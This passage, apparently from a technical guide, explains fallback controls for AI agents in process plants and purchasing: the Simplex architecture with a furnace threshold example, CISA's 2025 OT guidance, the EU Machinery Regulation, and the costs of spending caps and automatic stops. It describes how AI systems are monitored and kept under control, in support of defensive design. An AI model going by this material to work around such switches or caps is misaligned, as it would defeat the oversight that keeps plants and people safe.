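Shutting a process down can itself do harm, for example if it stops the cooling of a hot vessel. Alternatively, a complex controller can run the process and a simple one can take over when necessary. Computer scientists call this the *Simplex architecture*. Engineers verify only the simple controller and the switch between the two, so the complex controller can be an AI system that nobody can verify.

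The switch must act while the simple controller can still keep the process safe. Suppose a furnace must never exceed 950°C. A monitor reads the temperature every minute, and the temperature can rise by 5°C between readings. After the simple controller turns down the burners, stored heat can raise the temperature by up to another 20°C. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller by the time it reads 925°C. If it does, the furnace stays within its limit whatever the AI system requests.

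The guarantee depends on these figures. If someone fits stronger burners that heat the furnace by 10°C a minute, switching at 925°C is too late. Taking over can also be expensive, because gears that cool too early may have to be scrapped.

In *AAOSC*, Mansouri, Reuthe and colleagues (2026) propose a similar fallback for agents in process plants. Their agents adjust the process over seconds to minutes. If communication fails or conditions become abnormal, the plant returns to a safe basic control policy instead of shutting down abruptly. They describe the design but do not prove that the basic policy is safe from every state the agents might leave the plant in. Three of the four authors work for SiC Systems, which has an interest in the approach.

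A purchasing department can use the same arrangement. If an automatic stop blocks the agents, a fixed rule such as "order 400 castings when stock falls below 500" can take over until a person has found the fault. Engineers can't prove this rule safe the way they can for a furnace with a known heating rate, because suppliers are less predictable, but staff can at least predict what the rule will order.

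### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, though an ordinary factory could follow most of it. *Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries published the guidance in December 2025, with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed first.

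Its clearest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It gives unreliability and invented information as the reasons. It also recommends that operators:

- limit AI systems' active control of equipment without a person involved;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent connection back in;
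- log the AI system's actions under an identity of its own.

CISA places language models mainly in the business network, where they can work on exported data, and simpler predictive models closer to the machines. An agent that plans orders fits this arrangement easily, but one that also changes machine settings would need a narrow, controlled route for its proposals, like the form and executor described above.

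To keep manual control as a fallback, a plant has to keep practising it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The guidance is based on expert judgment and includes no tests of its recommendations. Several security companies and the oil company BP contributed to it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Some limits will soon be compulsory for machines sold in the European Union. The 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers robots and milling machines, but not software that only plans stock or orders.

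For machines whose behaviour can evolve and that operate with some autonomy, the control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create danger.

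Safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour must go through a stricter procedure, in which an independent body assesses them before sale. A manufacturer can avoid this by using a conventional interlock for the safety function and AI only for optimisation. The planned requirements on human oversight will apply in addition.

### When a limit blocks the right response

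A hard limit is most likely to block the right response in an emergency, because that response then looks unusual. If the usual foundry burns down, an agent may have to spend €100,000 on castings from elsewhere within a day, which a weekly cap of €60,000 would prevent. The budget cap that steadied the Beer Game avoided this problem because the experimenters knew total demand in advance.

Suppose that once every two years a serious error makes the agents spend their whole weekly budget, and the company can't recover 40% of it. One emergency a year requires €100,000, and one every five years requires €200,000. A blocked emergency order costs €15,000 if a person takes a day to raise the cap, and €2,000 if they take an hour. The table shows the average yearly cost.

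| Weekly cap | Loss from errors | Total if raising the cap takes a day | Total if it takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | €12,000 | €30,000 | €14,400 |
| €120,000 | €24,000 | €27,000 | €24,400 |
| €240,000 | €48,000 | €48,000 | €48,000 |

The middle cap is best if raising it takes a day, but the tightest is best by a wide margin if raising it takes an hour. A company that wants tight limits should therefore have someone on call who can raise them. Each increase should be for a stated purpose and amount, and should expire automatically. Otherwise each emergency leaves the cap higher, until it no longer limits anything.

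Automatic stops also disrupt work when they trigger by mistake. CISA lists false alarms from AI systems as a cause of unnecessary downtime. If a stop examines 1,000 actions a day and wrongly reacts to one in 1,000, it interrupts the plant about once a day, and staff will soon want to disable it. A company can limit the disruption by having the stop block only the kind of action that triggered it, so that a suspicious purchase doesn't also halt the forklifts.

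People should be able to raise a spending cap during a shortage, but not a vessel's pressure limit. The cap protects against a loss that the company may choose to risk, while exceeding the pressure limit could kill someone.
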